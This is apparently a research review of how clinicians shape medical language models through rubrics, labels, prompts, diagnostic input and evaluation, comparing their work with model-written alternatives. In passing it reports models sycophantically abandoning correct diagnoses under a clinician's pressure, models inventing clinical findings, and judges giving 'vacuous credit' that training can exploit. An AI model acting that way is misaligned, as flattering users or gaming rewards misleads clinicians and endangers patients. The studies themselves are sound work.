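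The team distilled the principles from the corrected rubrics, so this result shows that corrections can be reused, but it doesn't show that doctors can skip making them. Distilling principles from the uncorrected drafts would have tested whether the corrections were needed, and the team doesn't report doing so.

GPT-5.1 then wrote principle-based rubrics for another 16,872 questions, with no further question-by-question review. Training on the larger set raised the HealthBench Hard score from 24.4 to 27.2, a bigger gain than the corrections had produced, and the safety score from 80.7 to 87.2. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on the same set improved from 46.8 to 59.5 on HealthBench. The team didn't train this larger model on the drafts or on the corrected rubrics, so it is unknown whether the corrections would have helped it as much.

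The physicians worked 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, for a total of $15,172.80:

- $15,172.80 ÷ 7,034 questions = $2.16 per question
- 632.2 hours ÷ 7,034 questions = 5.4 minutes per question

Each question needed three preference labels and, on average, 1.34 rounds of review by two physicians. If the total of about 630 hours covers all of that, each reading took a little under a minute. If it covers only the reviews, each took about two minutes. Either is quick for checking up to 20 criteria, and slower reviewers might have corrected more. At $100 an hour, a modest rate for an American physician, the work would have cost about $63,000, which is cheap for a company that trains models.

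### Reusable criteria against case-by-case rubrics

Yang and colleagues at Optum, an American health technology company, distilled 29 reusable criteria from only one of HealthBench's themes, a set of 477 health data tasks such as turning a rough account of a visit into a structured note. Software grouped similar criteria, and two domain experts from the lab checked a sample of the grouping. The paper doesn't say whether the experts were clinicians.

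For each question, a model rates how relevant each of the 29 criteria is and keeps the best matches, usually 11 or 12. This step is essential because criteria lose their context when they are made general. For example, the criterion "The answer should provide a combination therapy" is right for tuberculosis but wrong for most complaints. An 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 0.345 out of 1 on health data tasks with the selection step and 0.051 without it.

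The team trained the same model with different rewards and scored the results against the physicians' original criteria:

| Reward used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| One general instruction to be helpful and follow the user's request | 0.278 |
| A rubric that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question | 0.321 |
| The 29 reusable criteria, with selection | 0.345 |

GPT-4.1's rubrics, which no clinician had edited, produced nearly two thirds of the improvement over the general instruction, and the physician-derived criteria added the remaining 36%. That is close to ClinAlign's 39% on HealthBench, but the baselines and tests differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

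The comparison with physicians' case-by-case rubrics is less precise, because Yang and colleagues call the reusable criteria "competitive" with them but show this only in a chart. The 29 reusable criteria may also have had a small advantage, because they probably draw on the test conversations as well as the training ones. The experts checked 500 criteria, which the team describes as 10% of the total. The total was therefore about 5,000, which matches the number in all 477 conversations, at an average of 10.5 each.

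The reusable criteria also did best at both model sizes on a Chinese test with its own expert-written criteria. The trained model's answers averaged 364 tokens, down from 683 before training, so longer answers can't explain the gain, as they partly did for *MeditronFO*.

In one example, a user asked for a structured note about a child with an ear infection. Before training, the larger, 32-billion-parameter model added examination findings that nobody had reported, such as a bulging eardrum. After training, it recorded only what the user had described. This is an improvement because the next doctor to read the record may act on an invented finding.

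### Training on criteria that models wrote

If GPT-4.1's rubrics can do this well, doctors may not need to write criteria at all, and several teams train on model-written ones. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Baichuan-M2*, trained a model specifically to write rubrics and compared them with experts' choices in 100 cases. GPT-4.1 judged the two 92.7% consistent. However, the experts chose from candidates that the team's own pipeline had generated, so the check would miss any important criterion the pipeline never suggested. The finished medical model still did well, scoring 34.7 on HealthBench Hard in Lyu and colleagues' comparison. That is slightly above the 33.4 of their own 30-billion-parameter model, though the two differ in much more than their rubrics.

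Improving model-written rubrics can also raise scores substantially. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), pooling rubrics from several models raised the HealthBench Hard score by 6.69 points over the best single model's rubrics, and letting the judge choose among three marks instead of two added another 3.69. Each gain is larger than the 1.7 points that physicians' corrections added in ClinAlign, but the comparison is rough because the projects differ.

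In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed criteria become less useful as a model improves, because more of its answers meet them, and a criterion that every answer meets has no effect on training. They trained a second version of the same model to write new criteria during training, and rewarded it when the criteria separated answers of different quality. This worked better than training on fixed rubrics. The second model was also rewarded for writing criteria similar to the existing HealthBench ones, so physicians still had an influence, but a variant that never saw those criteria also made gains.

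*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) provides evidence against relying on model-written criteria. Models asked to write rubrics for HealthBench questions captured some of the intent of the physicians' rubrics but missed their finer clinical detail.

In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (October 2026), Skalnes, Price and colleagues examined what those differences mean for improving a model. Their case study is entirely medical, but they trained no model. They had GPT-5.6-Terra, a recent OpenAI model, answer 105 HealthBench questions. Three other models each wrote a rubric for every question, seeing only the question. GPT-5.6-Terra then edited its answers to meet every criterion in a model-written rubric, changing as little as possible. If those rubrics captured what physicians look for, the edited answers should also have met more of the physicians' criteria.

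Revising answers to meet model-written rubrics mostly did not help them meet physicians' criteria. With rubrics from Anthropic's Opus-5, the revised answers met 11% of the physicians' criteria they had previously failed. With the other two models' rubrics, the gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When GPT-5.6-Terra instead made its answers worse so that they failed the model-written criteria, they failed 55 to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met. Model-written rubrics seem good for detecting bad answers but poor for improving good ones.

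Draft rubrics may have helped so much in ClinAlign because Qwen3-4B started at 5.2 on HealthBench Hard, so its answers had plenty of faults that any competent rubric would catch. A strong model has fewer of these faults, and those that remain may be ones that physicians notice and models don't. If so, physicians' criteria should matter more as models improve.

Some of the gap that Skalnes and colleagues found may instead be ordinary disagreement between any two rubric writers. Shah and colleagues found that two clinicians' rubrics for the same case often ranked notes differently, so an answer edited to satisfy one physician might gain little on another's rubric. Skalnes and colleagues had no second set of physicians' rubrics to compare.

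### Clinicians' labels against a model's labels

Clinicians can also supply labels instead of criteria. Jang, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLMs for Identifying and Prioritizing Important Medical Jargons*, trained models to pick out the medical terms in a health record that matter most to the patient reading it. Two physicians had marked such terms in 90 notes, and GPT-4o marked them in another 9,995 after seeing two of the physician-marked notes as examples. The team fine-tuned small models on one set or the other and compared the terms they picked with the physicians' choices.

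They measured success with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the right terms and adds few wrong ones. This is how the strongest of the small models, DeepSeek 8B, did under a strict and a loose rule for matching terms:

| Training | F1, strict | F1, loose | Errors in one batch of test notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.409 | 0.443 | 120 |
| Physicians' notes | 0.431 | 0.424 | 80 |
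| GPT-4o's notes | 0.401 | about 0.425 | 115 |

Training on physicians' labels for about 80 notes per round worked as well as or better than training on more than a hundred times as many labels from GPT-4o. The physicians' advantage was clearest in the number of errors. But F1 varied by around 0.05 between batches of test notes, so neither kind of training clearly improved this model's F1. Weaker models gained more from the physicians' labels. Mistral 7B's F1, for example, rose from 0.345 to 0.428 under the strict rule.

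The comparison also changes both the labeler and the notes, since GPT-4o labeled discharge summaries from a different source. A clinician marked 100 of those summaries, and the overlap with GPT-4o's choices was only 0.255 on a scale where 1 is identical. Training one model on the clinician's labels and another on GPT-4o's labels for the same notes would have been a cleaner test. The standard for judging the models is also debatable because the aim was to help patients but, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge, physicians alone decided which terms patients needed.

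Labels and synthetic text may work better together than either does alone. *DualAlign* (2026), a project on recognising symptoms of Alzheimer's disease in clinical text, added synthetic sentences to a small gold-standard set. The sentences were modelled on how real patients' symptoms progress, and the combined set gave better results than the gold-standard set alone.

### When the "experts" are models

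In *LLM4Sweat*, Lin and Wei-Kocsis (2025) fine-tuned two very small models to answer questions about hyperhidrosis, a condition that causes excessive sweating. The abstract describes "clinical and psychological specialists" who assess the model's answers, and the approved answers go back into training. Accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.5% for one model and from 82.5% to 90% for the other. Someone who only skimmed the abstract would probably count the study as good evidence that involving clinicians helps.

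A leading language model stood in for the specialists, as the paper explains later. The test had only 80 questions, so the improvements amount to five more correct answers for one model and six for the other. GPT-5 had written the 180 original training vignettes from the test questions themselves. The "expert" step added 40 more examples, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of clinicians' corrections and mainly shows that a model gets slightly better with 22% more training data.

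In *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (Cho, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the "expert" that guides the writing of synthetic notes is a small language model rather than a clinician, although people did check the results.

### Small models, single runs and borrowed yardsticks

Most of these experiments used models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones most people use. It's unclear which way this biases the results, because a stronger model has less to learn from a basic rubric but is more likely to occasionally produce an excellent answer that a doctor's criterion can reward.

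Results also vary by chance between training runs, so a gap of two to four points between single runs is weak evidence. Yang and colleagues estimated uncertainty by resampling the test questions, which doesn't show how much the results would change if they trained the models again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of how models learn to exploit rubric rewards, reports each training run separately, and ClinAlign would be easier to judge if it did the same.

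The biggest problem is that physicians' criteria are used both to train the models and to grade them. In *APTER*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had physicians build a framework of criteria, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on rubrics derived from it. The model's HealthBench score rose from 44.9 to 60.3, while its scores on two medical exams rose by less than a tenth of a point each. A newer model in the same study gained 7.2 points on one exam, but this kind of training still seems mainly to change how a model answers rather than what it knows. That can be valuable, since a patient may need to hear "go to hospital now" more than a list of rare diseases. But after training on the corrected rubrics, Qwen3-4B scored 22.9 on HealthBench Hard, above GPT-5.1-Instant's 20.8, and such a small model is unlikely to be the safer adviser.

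The model judges add another weakness. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", where a judge gives a high mark for a criterion even though the answer lacks the required information. Training then reinforces any phrasing that earns such marks. The physicians' rubrics are also an imperfect standard. Skalnes and colleagues compared physicians' own answers with answers a model had written to satisfy an unrelated rubric, and the physicians' answers scored higher on the physicians' rubrics only about 60% of the time.

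None of these experiments measured whether patients understood more, made better choices or came to less harm. A modest step in that direction would be for clinicians who had never seen the rubrics to do a blind comparison of answers from ClinAlign's two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained on the drafts and one on the corrections. The models already exist, and at ClinAlign's rates the doctors would cost a few thousand dollars.

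## Experiments on who writes the prompt and supplies the clinical judgement

Clinicians can also change what a model does without retraining it, by writing its instructions or telling it what they think is wrong with the patient. Experiments on this are quick to run, because researchers can change the prompt and rerun the same cases the same day. Even so, few studies compare a clinician's prompt with an equally careful one written by someone else.

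### A physician, two laypeople and an optimiser

The study that comes closest is *Do Clinicians Know How to Prompt?* (Yao, Jaafar and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to turn conversations between doctors and patients into sections of a clinical note. One licensed physician and two people with no medical background rewrote the same generic prompt, with the same five example conversations for each of 14 sections.

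The remaining method in the comparison was *automatic prompt optimisation*. A model writes a note from the current prompt. A model then compares that note with the reference note, lists the prompt's faults and rewrites the prompt, and the cycle repeats.

The team scored the notes on the words (ROUGE-1) and medical terms (UMLS-F1) they shared with the reference notes. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

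| Who changed the prompt | GPT-3.5's notes: words | GPT-3.5's notes: medical terms | GPT-4's notes: words | GPT-4's notes: medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (generic prompt) | 23.5 | 32.8 | 25.0 | 33.1 |
| Physician | 24.0 | 32.8 | 24.1 | 31.8 |
| Laypeople | 25.8 | 33.3 | 23.9 | 31.9 |
| GPT-3.5 as optimiser | 24.2 | 32.5 | 23.2 | 28.9 |
| GPT-4 as optimiser | 27.9 | 36.9 | 30.0 | 35.3 |
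| GPT-4, then the physician | 26.9 | 36.6 | 28.8 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4, then laypeople | 26.7 | 33.4 | 28.3 | 32.7 |

The physician's prompt did about as well as the generic one, and GPT-4's optimised prompts beat both. Medical knowledge made a visible difference only in the last two rows, where people edited GPT-4's prompts. After the laypeople's edits, the notes scored about three points lower on medical terms. The physician's edits did not lower that score, presumably because a doctor knows which instructions are safe to remove.

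The physician side also compared 100 pairs of notes and preferred those from its own edited prompts 75% of the time, against 22% for the unedited ones. People tend to like their own work, so this is weak evidence of better notes. But Yao and colleagues point to a plausible reason. The optimised prompts made the model write "None" wherever information was missing, and the physician removed the instructions to do so, which lowers the overlap with the reference note but probably makes the note nicer to read.

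With only one physician in the study, another doctor might have written a much better prompt.

### Newer tests of prompts

*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) applied a stronger optimiser to a different task, deciding whether a note contains a medical error. The optimiser, GEPA, runs the current prompt on small batches of notes. A second model then rewrites the prompt using the mistakes, along with the faulty sentence and its correction. GEPA keeps any prompt that does best on at least one note in a separate set, to avoid settling too early on a single approach.

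GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.9% with the benchmark's standard prompt to 78.5% with the optimised one. The two doctors who took the same test scored 79.6% and 71.6%. On the part of the test made from real hospital notes, GPT-5 scored 72.9%, below both doctors' scores on those questions. The two smallest models did not improve with the optimised prompt, perhaps because they couldn't follow the longer instructions or didn't know enough medicine to use them.

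Myles and colleagues had no clinician write a competing prompt, so they can't say whether the optimiser writes better prompts than a doctor. The optimiser also relied on human judgement, because it learned from 2,189 notes in which annotators had planted and marked errors. They suggest that clinicians review the finished prompt before anyone uses it. That seems a good use of a doctor's time, because a prompt is about a page of ordinary text that a doctor can read, unlike a model's weights.

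Expert prompts can make some models perform worse. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) tested whether models reach the same conclusions as published reviews of medical evidence, using a basic prompt and an "expert-guided" one. The expert-guided prompt helped the five models that had done worst with the basic prompt but hurt several of the best. The performance of DeepSeek V3, which had been the top model, dropped by nearly 20%. The 2023 results hint at the same pattern, since human rewrites slightly helped GPT-3.5 and slightly hurt GPT-4. A strong model may already have a better method than the one the expert spells out.

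GPT-5 still gained nearly 12 points from an optimised prompt, so good instructions can help strong models too. The optimiser's main advantage was probably that it tested each prompt on real examples and discarded the ones that failed. A clinician who did the same might do just as well, but it would take a lot of time.

For some tasks the choice of prompt may hardly matter. *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* (2026) compared three prompt designs for writing rehabilitation discharge reports with GPT-5.2. Two physicians, who didn't know the source of each report, rated the reports from all three designs above human-written ones. Despite the title, the differences between the designs were not statistically significant, though a study of 20 cases would detect only large differences.

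### The Ghent workshop

These experiments score prompts against a fixed idea of a good answer. Clinicians at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium worked on the earlier step of deciding what a good answer is. In *Tailoring Discharge Summaries to Health Care Providers’ Needs*, Deschepper (2026) explains that engineers or a single physician often write the prompts for summarising discharge letters, although a GP and a surgeon may want different things from the same letter.

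Twenty-six health care providers, mostly physicians, from three hospitals and two GP networks spent two 15-minute sessions in October 2024 describing their ideal summary. They produced 170 ideas, including 40 about structure and layout and 27 about follow-up. Two researchers split the ideas into the smallest pieces that could each become an instruction, and turned these into a 110-item questionnaire. Each possible answer had a ready-made line of prompt. When 33 clinicians filled in the questionnaire, a script combined the lines for each clinician's answers into a personal prompt. It also used the most common answers to build shared prompts for everyone and for each type of provider.

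GPs more often wanted to know about medication changes and care programmes the patient had joined. Specialists more often wanted to know about interventions performed during the stay and about life-threatening allergies, which a GP's records probably already list. The largest gaps were around 25 percentage points, or about four people in groups of roughly 15, so another workshop could easily produce a different list.

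*Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026) reports the first test of the project's output. In it, 31 clinicians each checked GPT-4o's summaries of 30 letters. A physician had adapted the letters from the records of patients who had died. The summaries followed the requested layout 88% of the time and got the content right 78% of the time. The clinicians rated nearly 70% of them good or very good overall.

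Medication was the weakest section, with 68% of content correct and invented information in 8% of judgements. Much of the invented information was about whether a drug had been started, stopped or changed. One letter listed vitamin D on admission but not at discharge, and the model labelled it "unchanged". The clinicians' own instructions caused some of the trouble, because raters interpreted phrases such as "Show temporary medication" differently.

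The clinicians' overall ratings depended on whether the content was right. Layout made no detectable difference, although it had attracted the most ideas in the workshop. That may only be because the layout was usually good enough.

The evaluation can't show whether the workshop helped, because every summary came from one shared prompt, with no comparison to, for example, a prompt that an engineer wrote in ten minutes. The personal prompts, which were the main novelty, also remain untested. The raters came from the same institutions that had helped shape the shared prompt.

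### When a clinician's opinion helps a model

A clinician can also give the model an opinion about a particular patient. Lam and colleagues tested this in a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, a summary on HealthManagement.org, they gave five models 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. Resident physicians worked through cases without AI and wrote a *differential diagnosis*, a list of possible causes in order of likelihood. When the models also saw the residents' pooled lists, they included the correct diagnosis more often and ranked it first more often. A single resident's list sometimes improved a model's answer and sometimes made it worse.

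Pooling residents' diagnoses makes the list much more likely to include the right one. Suppose each resident has a 40% chance of listing the right diagnosis. If five residents think independently, the chance that at least one lists it is 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%. Real residents tend to miss the same rare diseases, so the actual chance would be lower, but a model could still improve considerably just by copying from the pooled list. A fair test of what the model adds would compare its answer with that list.

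Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested what happens when the clinician is wrong. They ran 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 20 times each on 21 configurations of eight models. The models first worked alone, then saw either an expert's list, which contained the right diagnosis, or a misleading list, which left it out and suggested next steps that an inexperienced clinician might take. The instructions still asked for an independent analysis.

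With the expert list, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 configurations improved. With the misleading list, they included it 5.4 points less often. The drop ranged from none for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting to 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

If a clinician's list contains the right answer a fraction *p* of the time, these averages give a rough break-even point:

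- average change = 20.4 × *p* − 5.4 × (1 − *p*)
- this is zero when *p* = 5.4 ÷ 25.8 = 0.21

So sharing an opinion improves the model's list of diagnoses, on average, as long as the clinician is right more than about a fifth of the time, which most doctors would be.

But this is the wrong thing to maximise. When the right diagnosis is already on the doctor's list, a model that repeats it adds little, except perhaps by ranking it higher. Lopez and colleagues accept that part of the 20-point gain comes from this kind of repetition. The doctor needs the model most when the right diagnosis is missing from the list, but sharing the list then makes the model less likely to supply it. They therefore recommend that doctors using models that tend to agree with the user get the model's answer before sharing their list.

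The echo also appears when real doctors use a model. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, physicians worked with a version of GPT-4 prompted to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had gone first, and in 3% when the model had gone first. A doctor who goes first therefore learns very little from the model's agreement.

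Lopez and colleagues also had the simulated clinician argue with each model after it had chosen a diagnosis, pressing for either the correct one or a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o switched to the correct diagnosis in 100% of the cases it had got wrong and to the wrong one in 97% of those it had got right. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting accepted only 26% of arguments for the correct diagnosis and 6% of those for a wrong one. Most models fell between these two and switched to a correct diagnosis more readily than to a wrong one, so the medical content of the arguments had some effect.

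Models differed in how they responded when a clinician gave reasons for a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 without extra reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis 46% of the time when the clinician explained the wrong one, and 17% of the time when the clinician just asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 43% of the time with an explanation and 74% without. A doctor can't be expected to know which way a given model will respond.

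Putting a statement that began "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's reasoning reversed much of the harm from misleading lists. Those lists had reduced how often GPT-5 included the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and the statement eliminated that drop. It didn't reduce the benefit of expert lists, so a hospital could add it to every request without waiting for doctors to notice that they are unsure.

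The fix worked less well for suggestions that could kill a patient. Across three models and three versions of the fix, the share of moderately harmful suggestions that a model repeated in more than half its runs fell from 24% to 1%. The share of potentially fatal suggestions repeated at least once fell from 30% to 24%, and GPT-5 repeated more of them under one version than it had without the fix.

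Another option is to withhold the doctor's opinion from the model and combine their lists of diagnoses afterwards. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025) did this for more than 2,000 vignettes. Mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than single physicians, single models, groups of physicians and groups of models. Their advantage over groups of models suggests that doctors contributed something that extra models did not. Newer models may have narrowed that advantage.

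### Clinicians who direct a coding agent

A coding agent can turn a clinician's instructions into a new model. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) let clinicians describe in ordinary language the tool they wanted. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote the code, trained a model and tried up to 30 changes, keeping those that improved a metric fixed at the start. All 12 tasks were about medical images, such as finding fractures on X-rays, so the results are weak evidence about how to build a medical language model.

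One task was to detect a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a drain, so many X-rays that show a collapsed lung also show a drain. A model can therefore score well by detecting the drain. A clinician warned the agent about this. The training images had no labels for drains, so the agent suggested building a drain detector first, and the clinician agreed.

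The new model was much better at recognising collapsed lungs in patients without drains than a model built without the warning. On images from a hospital in Nagoya, its AUROC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.90, compared with 0.70 for the other model. Images with drains made up 19% of its false alarms, compared with 40% for the other model.

This is close to an ablation of a single piece of clinical advice, and the effect is large. However, the advice may not have needed to come from a clinician. Other developers already knew about the problem and had published a set of drain labels, so an engineer who had read their work could have given the same warning.

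The agent also advised clinicians. When one asked for a model to outline the heart's chambers on chest X-rays, the agent explained that the chambers' edges are hard to see there and recommended outlining the whole heart as the main target.

Six clinicians tried the system and filled in a questionnaire. All six found communication efficient and felt the agent understood their goals, but three wanted extensive outside testing before clinical use. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare the system with an ordinary team of developers, partly because most programmers now use coding agents themselves.

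The clinicians' caution seems right. The agent's user guide for the collapsed-lung model gives a default setting that misses about 40% of cases, next to a remark that a missed case does more harm than a false alarm.

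## Studies that replace clinicians with a model in testing

Developers test a model each time they change it, and clinicians take a long time to read the answers, so companies would particularly like another model to do this job. Whether a model can replace clinicians depends on what clinicians contribute to a test, which is easiest to see by comparing the tests they write with ordinary exam questions.

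### What exam questions miss

Leading models now score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, where each question supplies all the facts needed to answer it. *MedHELM*, which sorts medical work into 121 tasks with the help of 29 clinicians, found more mixed results. On a scale from 0 to 1, most models scored 0.76 to 0.89 on communicating with patients and 0.74 to 0.85 on writing notes, but only 0.61 to 0.76 on supporting clinical decisions and 0.53 to 0.63 on administrative work. The scale combines different kinds of test, so the gaps between categories are approximate, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

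In 2025, Johri and colleagues published CRAFT-MD, which tests models in conversation. According to *MeditronFO*, it showed that models with excellent results on exam-style questions did significantly worse on the same cases when they had to talk to a patient.

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what goes wrong in such conversations. Its 333 cases were written by 35 clinicians from Canada and China. In each case, a model has 32 turns to question a simulated patient, order tests and record a diagnosis. The clinicians listed the topics the model must ask about (typically four) and the actions it must take (typically five). To pass, a model must do everything on the list, follow the case's rules for carrying out the actions, and get the diagnosis right.

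Claude Opus 5 did best of 31 models. It diagnosed 90.7% of the cases correctly but passed only 29.4%, mainly because it took all the required actions in 44.1% of cases. The average model diagnosed 73.6% correctly and passed 13.4%.

Some of this gap arises because errors compound across steps. A model that takes each of five required actions 85% of the time will take all five in only 44% of cases (0.85⁵) if its errors are independent. Fang and colleagues give no pass rate for practising doctors, who surely skip steps too, so we can't tell from the 29.4% how far the models fall short of ordinary care. But a skipped test can harm a patient even when the model has guessed the diagnosis correctly, and an exam question would not reveal the omission.

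Exam-style questions can also overstate the ability of a model that is bad at conversation. DeepSeek-v4-flash diagnosed 64.2% of the cases from a written summary but 18.0% when it had to question the patient. GPT-5.4 did 12.9 percentage points better in conversation than from the summary, perhaps because it could order tests.

Clinicians' lists of requirements also have gaps. In a case of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, a small model that Fang and colleagues had trained on these cases passed despite producing garbled sentences, because the list didn't require coherent speech.

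Models seem to have the most trouble meeting the criteria that clinicians write for one particular case. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 141 physicians in China built 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. Eleven leading models met 60.2% of the general criteria that recur across cases, such as giving suitable disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those about the medical content of the individual case. Every model had this gap. The team had discarded cases on which earlier models scored above 50%, which partly explains the low scores but doesn't obviously explain the gap.

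Tests like this take a lot of physician time. Each case took a physician 8 to 16 hours to write, for a total of about 30,000 hours before review. Having a model write the criteria might reduce that time.

### The Canvas Medical comparison

Shah and colleagues tested this approach at Canvas Medical, an American company that makes electronic health record software. Its Hyperscribe product turns a recording of a visit into entries in the patient's chart. The company collected 823 short cases, 736 from real visits by 168 patients and 87 invented.

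For every case, two clinicians from a group of 20 each wrote a rubric independently, making 1,646 in total. Each rubric passed the company's check that it ranked its author's favourite note above their least favourite. OpenAI's o3 also wrote one rubric per case from the same transcript and patient history.

The company then ran seven versions of Hyperscribe on every case, producing ten notes per case each time. The scoring model applied all three rubrics to each note, which gave three rankings of the same ten notes. Shah and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

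| Version | What changed | Median score | Tau, clinician and clinician | Tau, clinician and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | Prompts and safeguards | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | More structured data | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4 | Detection by section of the note | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5 | Newer underlying models | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6 | Switching models to save money | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
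| 7 | Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.55 means that two rubrics put 78% of the pairs of notes in the same order, and 0.42 means 71%. Chance would give 50%. In the first version, the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other much more than with the model's. By the last version there was no difference, mainly because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other than before.

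### Ceiling compression

Shah and colleagues call the main cause *ceiling compression*, meaning that any two raters agree less once nearly all the notes are good.

Suppose a note's score on a clinician's rubric is its true quality plus some variation due to that clinician's own tastes. If the tastes of two clinicians are unrelated, the correlation between their scores is:

correlation = (spread of quality)² ÷ [(spread of quality)² + (spread due to taste)²]

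If the notes' quality has a standard deviation of 20 points and each clinician's taste adds variation with a standard deviation of 10, the correlation between the two clinicians' scores is 400 ÷ 500 = 0.80. If the software improves until quality has a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation falls to 25 ÷ 125 = 0.20, although neither clinician has changed. The company's notes moved in this direction. In the last three versions, at least a quarter of the scores were 100%, and a rubric can't rank notes that all get full marks.

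Ceiling compression should also have lowered agreement between clinicians and the model, but agreement rose slightly. Shah and colleagues infer that the model's rubrics got better at ranking notes. This is puzzling because o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so the company apparently used the same rubrics for all seven versions.

A simpler explanation may be that the clinicians' rubrics were fitted to particular versions of Hyperscribe. The clinicians wrote them after comparing several of its notes, and the check kept the rubrics that best separated those notes. If most of the notes came from early versions, the clinicians' criteria would be suited to catching mistakes that later versions no longer made. The model wrote its criteria without seeing any of Hyperscribe's notes, so they would depend less on which version was under test.

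### How fair the comparison was

The company threw out nearly half of the clinicians' rubrics for failing a quality check, but it kept all of o3's rubrics without checking them. This probably made the model look worse than it would have with the same quality control. Checking o3's rubrics would have taken little extra work, because clinicians had already picked the best and worst notes for every case, and it would have directly tested whether the model's criteria match clinicians' preferences.

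Other features of the design raise all the agreement figures. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating what was already in the chart, and the typical clinician's rubric had only five criteria. Clinicians could also start from a pre-filled draft. No clinician ranked the ten notes directly; a model did all the scoring, so any quirks in its scoring affected all three rankings.

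The costs per rubric were very different:

- Clinicians: 17.7 minutes × $100 an hour = $29.50
- o3: about $14 ÷ 823 rubrics = $0.02

The clinicians' cost figure covers all the rubrics that passed the check, but the study used only about half of them, so each clinician-written rubric it used cost about $56. The $56 includes the time clinicians spent comparing notes and reviewing scores, whereas o3's $0.02 figure includes no checking.

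The cost difference matters less than the ratio suggests. The clinicians' 919 hours cost about $92,000 over five months, and the company can reuse their rubrics on every later version of the software. A developer with a few hundred cases can probably afford clinicians, but one that wants to test thousands of new cases a week can't.

Canvas Medical paid for the study, and four of the authors are its employees or contractors. The company gains if cheap, automatic tests become acceptable evidence that its product works. But Shah and colleagues recommend mixing clinicians' rubrics with the model's and using the clinicians' to check the model's. They don't claim that the model can replace clinicians.

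### Applying criteria that clinicians wrote

Models are likely to be better at applying scoring criteria than at writing them. Writing criteria requires knowing what matters for a particular patient, including things that nobody has mentioned, while applying them only requires deciding whether a given point appears in the answer. Training experiments also suggest that criteria written by models miss some of what physicians look for.

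Several teams have checked model judges against clinicians. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and two clinicians mark whether 300 answers fully applied a change in medical guidelines. The *MeditronFO* team checked AutoMOOVE, which automates the comparisons clinicians make on MOOVE.

Besides kappa, the table uses macro-F1 and the intraclass correlation (ICC). Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for criteria an answer meets and one for criteria it doesn't. The ICC measures how closely raters' scores match. For all three measures, 1 is perfect agreement.

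| Judge | Task | Measure | Judge and clinicians | Clinicians and each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, in Zheng and colleagues | Does the answer meet the criterion? (82,500 decisions) | Macro-F1 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| Gemma-4-31B, in *MeditronFO* | The same, for HealthBench (29,511 decisions) | Macro-F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Several models together, in *MedHELM* | How good is the answer? | ICC | 0.47 | 0.43 |
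| GPT-5, in Zeng and colleagues | Does the answer fully apply the new guideline? | Kappa | 0.705 | 0.760 |
| Gemma-4-31B, in AutoMOOVE | Which of two answers is safer? | Kappa | 0.311 | 0.306 |

OpenAI got a similar result when it checked GPT-4.1 as HealthBench's judge. Yang and colleagues report that the model ranked in the top half of physicians in six of the seven themes and was never in the bottom third.

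Model judges agree with clinicians roughly as well as clinicians agree with each other, but that level of agreement can be easy to reach. In *MedHELM*, BERTScore had an agreement of 0.44 with the clinicians' ratings, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other. BERTScore is a formula that compares an answer's wording with a reference text and uses no medical knowledge.

### Rankings survive a change of judge better than scores

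Judges can differ widely in how strict they are. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3% of the criteria as met, while GPT-5.1 marked only 36.9%. The team also trained a small judge, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' decisions. Its top five models and GPT-5.1's still had four in common.

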